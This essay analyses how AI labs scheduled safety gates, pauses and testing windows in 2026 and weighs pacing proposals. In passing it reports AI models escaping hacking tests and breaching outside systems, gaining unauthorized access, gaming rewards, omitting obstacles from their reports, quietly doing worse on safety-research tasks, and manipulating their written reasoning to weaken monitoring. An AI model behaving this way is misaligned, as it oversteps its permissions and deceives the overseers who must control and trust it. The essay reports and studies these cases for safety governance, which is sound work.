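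OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Neither Jain nor the company said publicly what the bar was. News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model (Beaumont, 2026) or decided not to release it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

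In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI may have fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 or accepted a slightly different set of faults. Scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests would help settle this.

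The November release also left OpenAI at most 38 days after the second pause, from October 23 to the end of November, to finish training, test the result and fix any problems. It may have done some of the testing during the pause.

### Where the computing power went

The August restriction on Astra hardly changed how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total. OpenAI reported that in the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent, while the amount allocated to other models rose 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

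These percentages also show roughly how the company had divided its computing power beforehand. If A is the Astra-class allocation and B is everything else, then 0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, so B was about 2.9 times A. With the earlier total set at 100 units, the rounded figures are:

| Reinforcement learning | Before the August 7 restriction | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
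| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

A hold that more than halved the work on Astra therefore cut the total by only about 2 percent. The July restriction had a much larger effect. OpenAI described a sharp decline in reinforcement learning after July 20, because it had shut down a service that training in general relied on. The August fall in Astra work started from that reduced level.

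Holding one model need not slow the lab, because researchers can use the model's chips for other work. OpenAI recognized this, writing that under new controls computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". OpenAI could therefore hold its most dangerous model at every gate in the framework and still use its other models to work toward its March 2028 target of an automated researcher.

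If OpenAI held Astra back to keep it out of insecure environments, the hold succeeded, and it was sensible to use the spare chips on weaker models. If the company wanted to give safety research time to catch up, moving the chips defeated much of the purpose. The weaker models may also have been dangerous. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had underestimated it.

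The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, and computing power isn't the same as progress. Researchers presumably worked on Astra because they expected to learn more from it than from the alternatives. But the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, the same month as the restriction. OpenAI's computing supply had grown a lot since it began counting in January 2025, which may explain part of the record.

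Monitoring has a more lasting effect on the schedule. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for monitored inference, the process by which models produce their answers and actions. If a 120-day training run consisted entirely of monitored inference, it would take 144 days on the same chips. With a fixed release date, those 24 days would come out of a 60-day testing window. The actual delay would be shorter, because a run also uses computing power to update the model's weights. Still, a lab that adds monitoring should plan for a longer run or set aside more chips. Otherwise, monitoring will reduce the time left for testing.

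### Did the gates work?

OpenAI's delays were real. It held its largest run for weeks, restricted its most capable model, stopped frontier training for another four weeks and gave up an October launch. It also moved staff to security and safety, and said the cost of the security work was great.

The decision on GPT-6.1 is the most convincing of these, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns before the model reached any customers. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when it would surely have preferred to talk about a new product. But the hold hurt OpenAI less than one might expect, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI's president was also expected at a White House event on the day of the conference, which gave the company another reason to appear careful.

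A less flattering reading is that OpenAI put important safeguards in place only after an incident, and still met its capability date. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already used similar monitoring elsewhere, but hadn't applied it to the tests in which the agents escaped.

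OpenAI told Axios that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, and this seems partly right. Some of Astra's alignment improvements came from changes to its pretraining data, which OpenAI almost certainly made before July. But the tighter isolation and wider monitoring mostly came later.

Both readings are right, but about different gates. OpenAI had a written gate for models with dangerous hacking skills and applied it to Astra without waiting for Astra to cause an incident, but it had no effective gate for hacking tests on an internal research model until after the break-in.

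OpenAI met its September date, but this is weak evidence that gates can withstand pressure from a capability target, because the research intern hardly depended on the models that the company held back. OpenAI's success rates for agents covered January to July, and its figures on their use ran to mid-August, when Astra was still under tight restrictions. Agents built on earlier models presumably did most of the research work. The 2028 target is likely to be a harder test, because the automated researcher could itself be the model that the framework requires OpenAI to halt.

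One of Pachocki's arguments could make such a halt difficult to maintain. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defenses, but he also says confidence in safety must limit how fast labs scale up their systems. Kahn called the argument circular. If better safeguards require smarter models, pausing the models also delays the safeguards. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August suggests a partial solution, since the company could let safety work resume first and keep the rest on hold.

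### Could OpenAI have missed the September target?

OpenAI announced its goal of building a research intern in October 2025 without publishing a test that the system would have to pass. It published a detailed definition 11 months later, together with the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

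The definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI didn't say how many of these the system had to complete or how much help it could have. A system could qualify whether it succeeded at one in ten of these tasks or nine in ten.

The evidence doesn't narrow this down much. In the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, and the definition includes tasks several times longer. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

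Gear Live also objected that the evidence was mostly about spending. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was running agents on more than $600 of computing power a day, and heavy users on more than $7,000. The most widely quoted figure, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, measures how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

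The claim may still have been true. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, and OpenAI published the intervention figure even though it made the intern look less independent. Customers who use OpenAI's coding agents would also have been suspicious of a wild exaggeration. The company would probably have missed its target only if its agents could hardly ever finish a multi-day task. Short of that, it had a lot of freedom to decide that it had succeeded.

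This freedom may help safety. If executives can declare success with whatever system they have in September, they have less reason to cut tests short to get a better one. A precise target would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would also put more pressure on the safety gates.

A precise capability target with vague safety criteria would be the worst combination, because managers would know exactly what the model still couldn't do but could keep arguing about whether the safety work was finished. OpenAI is currently vague about both the automated researcher it is targeting for 2028 and the safeguards for it. If it publishes a clear test for the researcher, it should also publish equally clear criteria for when the safeguards are complete, at the same time.

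### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, Anthropic said it had paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It said it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practice tasks, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's account.

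Anthropic's conditions for restarting reinforcement learning were more specific than OpenAI's promise to wait until it was confident. Anthropic built a classifier to detect models that tried to escape a test or unexpectedly reached the internet, and adapted it for use in training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready. Anthropic still judged for itself whether these conditions were enough.

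A narrow pause disrupts less work, so a lab may be more willing to use one, but it is also less likely to affect the schedule. If Anthropic's researchers could keep training in the remaining environments, they didn't have to leave many chips idle. The company didn't publish computing figures like OpenAI's, so it's unclear how much the pauses slowed it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* concluded that both companies were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping".

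Anthropic's holds from earlier in the year are in some ways more impressive, because it didn't wait for a public incident. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and returned those to use only after staff had fixed them.

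Also in the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to product work, and most had done so by early summer. Product work absorbed much of the delay, whereas a lab that shortens its testing window compromises safety. Anthropic didn't present the effort as a way to meet one of its Roadmap dates.

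Even so, Anthropic had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and OpenAI had made much the same mistake. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic's first search for past incidents was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Preparing for an outside review may have helped it find the gap sooner. But by the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its hacking evaluations while it was still planning that review.

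## Scheduling methods that protect safety work, and their costs

Most of the pauses in 2026 interrupted plans that had no time set aside for them. A lab can instead plan to postpone the release when a model is late, rather than shorten testing. Five scheduling methods can help with this, and a lab can use them together.

### Fix the testing window and let the date move

With this method, the lab fixes the testing time and works out the release date from that. If the model is ready on day 150 and testers need 60 days, the lab releases it on day 210 instead of day 180. If training finishes early, on day 110, the model can come out on day 170.

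Customers and sales staff then have to plan around a range. If the lab expects training to end between day 110 and day 160, it can announce a release between day 170 and day 220, and give a much firmer date once training ends.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. January is therefore the earliest start date for the run, not a deadline for the security work. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It's hard to tell how much that achieved without knowing how serious the issues were, and "satisfied" is a vague condition for starting the run.

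The length of the window has to depend on how long the safety work takes. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing AI development means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Sixty days should therefore be a minimum. If testers find a serious fault on day 55, the lab should add time to the sixty days for the repair and retest.

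Managers can get around the rule if they decide when a model counts as ready. A team that is running late could declare an unfinished model ready on day 130 and keep training it while testers work. By day 190 the 60 days would have passed, but testers would have spent some of them on a version that has since changed. To prevent this, the lab can wait to start the 60 days until the weights stop changing, and repeat any tests that later retraining could affect. This can cause delays, because a five-day repair may require another 20 days of tests.

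In the example, the lab also loses 30 days of sales, but it may lose much less of its research lead. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated the effect of delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. The delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Lifland was complaining that Anthropic's delay would hardly slow AI down, but the same estimate is encouraging for a lab deciding whether to wait.

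### Test earlier versions of the model

Testers can begin on a checkpoint and later test only what changed in the final model. Suppose they get a checkpoint on day 100 and use it to prepare and rehearse their tests. If they complete 25 of the 60 days of work this way, they need 35 days with the final model, and the lab can release it on day 185.

The benefit depends on how much of the early work still applies to the final model. On the S-shaped curve for software testing, testers find 26 percent of the findable problems in 30 days. Testers who have already spent 30 days on a checkpoint reach 44 percent if half of that effort carries over and 59 percent if all of it does.

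Skill at testing the model should carry over well from an earlier checkpoint to later ones, but a good result may not. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist described how a model that generally thinks in an aligned way can learn, when trained further to achieve very hard objectives, to bend its apparently well-meant reasoning to reach them. A good alignment result from an earlier checkpoint could therefore no longer hold after late reinforcement learning. A bad result is more informative, since the lab should assume the fault is still there unless somebody has fixed it.

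Labs still have to wait until they have the final model to measure the deciding capability scores, run the alignment tests, do the last trial of the monitors, and try to jailbreak the finished product with all its tools attached.

A lab can't test "only the differences" because nobody can list them. Programmers can see which lines of a program have changed, but even a little training shifts an enormous number of weights. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the company. So a lab should decide which tests to repeat by how much harm a wrong answer would do, even where it expects no change. It should also expect to waste some effort on early faults that later training would have removed.

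### Start slow safeguards from an early forecast

A lab can work out when to start on a slow safeguard with a simple formula:

start date = early estimate of when a model reaches the threshold − lead time − buffer

The early estimate should be a date by which the lab sees only a small chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance by March 2027, the safeguard takes nine months to build, and the lab wants a three-month buffer. Work then has to start in March 2026. If the lab planned from its median estimate of March 2028, it would start a year later, in March 2027. A model that crossed the threshold that month would have to wait at least nine months for its safeguard.

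A lab that made this forecast in December 2026 should have started nine months earlier. If it started immediately and nothing went wrong, it would finish in September 2027, but until then it would have to be ready to hold any model that crossed the threshold. Even when the formula gives a start date in the past, the lab can use it to estimate how long a hold may last.

Starting early costs money, and the lab may not need the safeguard that soon. Suppose the extra year of work costs $20 million and holding a finished model costs $50 million a month in lost business (both figures are invented). A 10 percent chance of a nine-month hold then has an expected cost of $45 million, so starting early is worth it even for a lab that cares only about revenue.

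The lab may also build the wrong safeguard. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring its models' written reasoning to check its alignment methods. According to Pachocki, it planned for this early, and when it released its first reasoning model, it hid the reasoning from users so that nobody would have a reason to train that reasoning to look good. Despite this early planning, the monitoring was becoming less reliable by September 2026, partly because models had learned to manipulate their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing it down.

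This is a better reason to choose carefully what to start early than to wait. Whatever the next model is like, a lab will almost certainly need isolated networks, records of what its models do and limits on who can reach the weights. It can start on these first, beginning with the part that takes longest. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic looked for the systems with the longest lead times when it studied isolated research environments. For safeguards that depend more on the model, the lab can pay for several cheap designs early and later choose which to build.

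### Pool the spare time in one buffer

Eliyahu Goldratt proposed a different way of using slack in his 1997 book *Critical Chain*. He thought that people add spare time to the estimate for each task and then waste it, for example by starting late. A late finish delays the next task, but an early finish seldom brings it forward. Planners using his method therefore remove the spare time from each task and put one shared buffer at the end of the chain of tasks.

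Suppose a lab has four tasks to finish before testing can start: preparing the data, pretraining, reinforcement learning and setting up the model for testers. It allows 30 days for each, including 10 spare days, so with 60 days of testing the plan takes 180 days. Without the spare time, the four tasks take 80 days.

The shared buffer can be smaller than the 40 days removed, because the tasks probably won't all run late together. If their delays are independent and follow a bell curve, a buffer of √(4 × 10²), or 20 days, protects the chain about as well as 10 days protected each task. But delays in one project tend to have common causes. If their correlation is 0.5, as Druker suggested for people working on the same component, the buffer has to be about 32 days. The whole plan then takes 172 days, with the buffer after testing, just before the gate.

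If the four tasks take 100 days instead of 80, they use up 20 days of the buffer. Testers still get 60 days, and the gate still opens on day 172. If the tasks take 120 days, they use up the whole buffer and run eight days over.

The lab has to decide beforehand how it will respond as delays use up the buffer. It might ask for an explanation when a third of the buffer is gone, and drop features or bring in staff from product work when two thirds are gone. Once the buffer is empty, each further day of delay should move the gate by a day, which in this case takes it to day 180. Without that rule, managers would probably take the eight days from testing.

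The lab should remove spare time only from tasks with a clear end, such as setting up the model, because testers find fewer problems when they have less time for an open-ended search.

Goldratt's method relies on people having padded their estimates, but most of Buehler's students took longer than even their worst-case estimates. If a lab cuts estimates like these, which have no spare time in them, the plan will be late from the first week. The lab should instead base its task times and buffer on records of its past training runs. An executive who sees 32 unassigned days in a plan may also want to promise customers an earlier release, so the person who controls the buffer shouldn't also be responsible for the release date.

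### Release in stages

The lab can also release a model in stages, widening access only when the previous stage has gone well. In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. Staging the release relieves some of the deadline pressure, because the lab can open the first stage on day 180 and delay the later stages until it has the evidence.

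Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations. The lab gives it to 20 partner companies, which together have 20,000 conversations a day with it. Over 30 days, or 600,000 conversations, the fault should turn up about six times, and the chance that it turns up at least once is over 99 percent. If the lab had gone straight to 50 million conversations a day, the fault would have turned up about 500 times on the first day.

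A fault that appears once in 100 million conversations has less than a 1 percent chance of turning up during the partner stage. After the full release, it would appear every other day. A small first stage can expose moderately rare faults if someone is checking for them, but it misses very rare ones.

This method uses real customers as testers, which is acceptable only if a single failure can't do terrible harm. A partner stage is a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, so the lab has to finish its dangerous-capability tests and secure the weights before anyone outside gets access. Executives may also treat the first stage as the launch and the later ones as a formality, particularly once partners have built products on the model.

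For an automated researcher, the order of stages matters more than the number of users, because the lab's own researchers would be among its first users. A lab could first allow ordinary coding under close monitoring, then safety research, and only then work on the next model. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has already delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

### Research with no known finish

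All five methods need an estimate of how long the safety work will take, and some of the most important work has no such estimate. OpenAI, for example, wrote in September 2026 that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI." RSI is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better AI models. In its full form, each model would build its successor without human help.

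A lab can still make this knowledge a gate. It only has to recognize that it lacks the knowledge, and keep its models from improving themselves without supervision until it has it. But it can't set a reliable date for the gate, because estimating one requires a list of tasks and some idea of how long similar tasks have taken. Engineers have isolated many networks, so a lab can estimate how long that will take, but nobody has ever shown that a system much more intelligent than its makers will stay safe while it redesigns itself.

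Suppose researchers have a constant 20 percent chance each year of solving the problem. The median time to a solution is then just over three years, but a lab would have to allow more than ten years to be 90 percent sure of having one. After three years of failure, the median remaining wait would still be just over three years. Tracking how much of a schedule buffer has been used doesn't help here, because it doesn't show how much work is left. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the problem has no solution the lab can find, the lab has at most a 70 percent chance of solving it by any date.

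On the more hopeful version of these numbers, the chance of a solution between December 2026 and OpenAI's target of March 2028 is about 24 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but with odds like these the company can't simply add the solution to its plan for 2028. It may not need the solution by then, because the automated researcher it describes would work under human supervision, which is a lesser step than full self-improvement and needs a less complete safety argument. A gate could allow the researcher to work only under supervision.

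A lab can set dates for its decisions even when it can't predict when it will get a result. OpenAI, for instance, could promise to publish by June 2027 what it has learned about supervising an automated researcher, and to postpone or narrow the March 2028 target if those findings fall short of a written standard. Labs can also set dates for individual experiments.

#### Whether AI will speed up the safety work

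OpenAI hopes that AI will shorten the wait, arguing that an automated researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Pachocki notes that past progress on alignment came together with general progress. Training models on human feedback was the key to the first AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning only became possible once there were reasoning models. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize to situations unlike their training anytime soon without help from more powerful AI.

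How long a lab must hold a dangerous model depends on which kind of research AI speeds up. Suppose that at the present pace the model is two years away and the safety work it needs will take four. The lab would have to hold the model for two years. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, the model arrives in one year and the safety work is done in two, so the hold falls to one year. If AI doubles only the speed of capabilities research, the model arrives in one year but the safety work still takes four, so the hold grows to three years.

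OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model's responses did not disclose that it was doing worse on the safety tasks. A lab should therefore separately measure how much AI speeds up its safety research, instead of assuming the same benefit as elsewhere. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace.

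Others doubt that such a gate would work even without a date. Under one popular proposal, a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that the auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments while the company pressed them to approve, and he expects dangerous models to get through with "a stamp of approval". He also compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

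Westover's argument seems right about auditors who approve a model unless they can prove it dangerous. If the lab instead needs a convincing case that the model is safe, the gate stays closed when nobody knows whether it is. But a rule that might keep the gate closed for ten years would come under enormous pressure, much of it from competitors.

### The cost of waiting alone

Competition is the main objection to all five methods. Moving the date and releasing in stages give rivals extra time. Early testing, early safeguards and unused buffers tie up people and computing power that could have gone into the next product. If a careful lab loses its customers to a careless one, the careless lab's models will matter most, and the careful lab's testing won't make those models safer.

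Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the standard model for this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. So executives might not choose longer testing even if they would all prefer it.

In September, Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. The events of the following months partly support him. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for a second time, from September 25 to October 23, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run and said that no incident had prompted it. Both companies survived, so a lab can wait a few weeks on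 its own.

Longer waits are harder to adopt. Amodei recommends a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. The Straits Times linked the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had recently dipped below their offering price. They rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, which is weak evidence that the news didn't greatly alarm investors.

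On the exponential testing curve, testers find 37 percent of the findable problems in 14 days, 86 percent in 60 days and 95 percent in 90 days. By that measure, Anthropic has adopted less than half of the protection it recommends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objected to this on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors do the same. Someone who thinks the danger is that great will find his argument hard to resist. Amodei doesn't think it is that great, and believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

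### Proposals that would bind several labs

A lab would not fall behind its competitors by waiting if all of them had to wait. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The signers wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier development.

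The signers didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. That probably helped them get so many signatures, but it also means the statement contains no safety gate, waiting period or date, only a request for the means to agree on such things later.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress on capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside the labs, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Under such a law, the government could follow a defined procedure to block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

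The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If such a model were ready on day 150, the lab couldn't use it this way until between day 210 and day 240. This would write a fixed testing window into law, but only for that one use of the model.

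#### How much delay the wait would buy

The wait alone would slow AI much less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

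Lifland used the group's modeling to estimate delays to two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Both estimates rest on the same group's work, so they don't confirm each other. Häggström's rougher calculation gave a delay of 84 days for the 14-day version, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits.

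In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period falls well short of that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he wants a pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement.

These critics measure how much the rule would slow the whole field. A rule that fails to do that can still protect testing, and two months is a long time for testers who have been getting days. But the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimates are generous because they apply the wait to every one of those improvements.

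#### Limits on computing power

Some critics would rather limit the inputs to AI research than argue about each model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that labs disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that a rule cap the share for capabilities research at 15 percent. In their example, a lab starts at 64 percent. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay a rapid acceleration of AI by a year if it began in January 2027. The cap would also prevent a lab from moving chips from a model on hold to capabilities work on other models, which OpenAI did with Astra.

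Such limits seem fairly easy to game, according to Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). A lab might, for example, call an experiment safety research when it mainly improves capabilities. Leicht expects that governments will need input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence, and complains that nobody has worked out how to run any of this. A cap on computing power wouldn't give testers more time with a particular model, so a lab would still need a minimum testing window.

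#### Regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks has a point about audits and embedded evaluators, which cost roughly the same whether a company has 50 employees or 5,000. His point is weaker for the waiting period. It wouldn't apply to a startup that adapts a small model for insurance claims, because the startup isn't building a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The rule would most affect the leading lab, which would have to keep its best researcher off capabilities work while others caught up.

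*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also wanting to let states pass stricter laws and to keep AI companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would probably have asked for protection from lawsuits too. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is disinterested, and lawmakers could still write a bad version of the plan. Exempting small models would meet much of Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customize, which leaves the models with few guardrails.

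#### China

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, replied that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Waiting would then lose less of the American lead, but it would still lose some, because Chinese labs also do their own research. A wait of two or three months risks much less of that lead than the years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary.

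#### Waiting without a law

Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, according to VandeHei and Allen, although the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits that would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold of intelligence.

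In the meantime, a lab could promise to wait 60 days if its main competitors promise the same. If they refused, the lab wouldn't have to wait, and their refusal would be public. But the wait applies to what a lab does with a model internally, which its competitors can't see. Each lab would need outside evaluators with enough access to confirm that nobody was using the new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord encourages other labs to do so.
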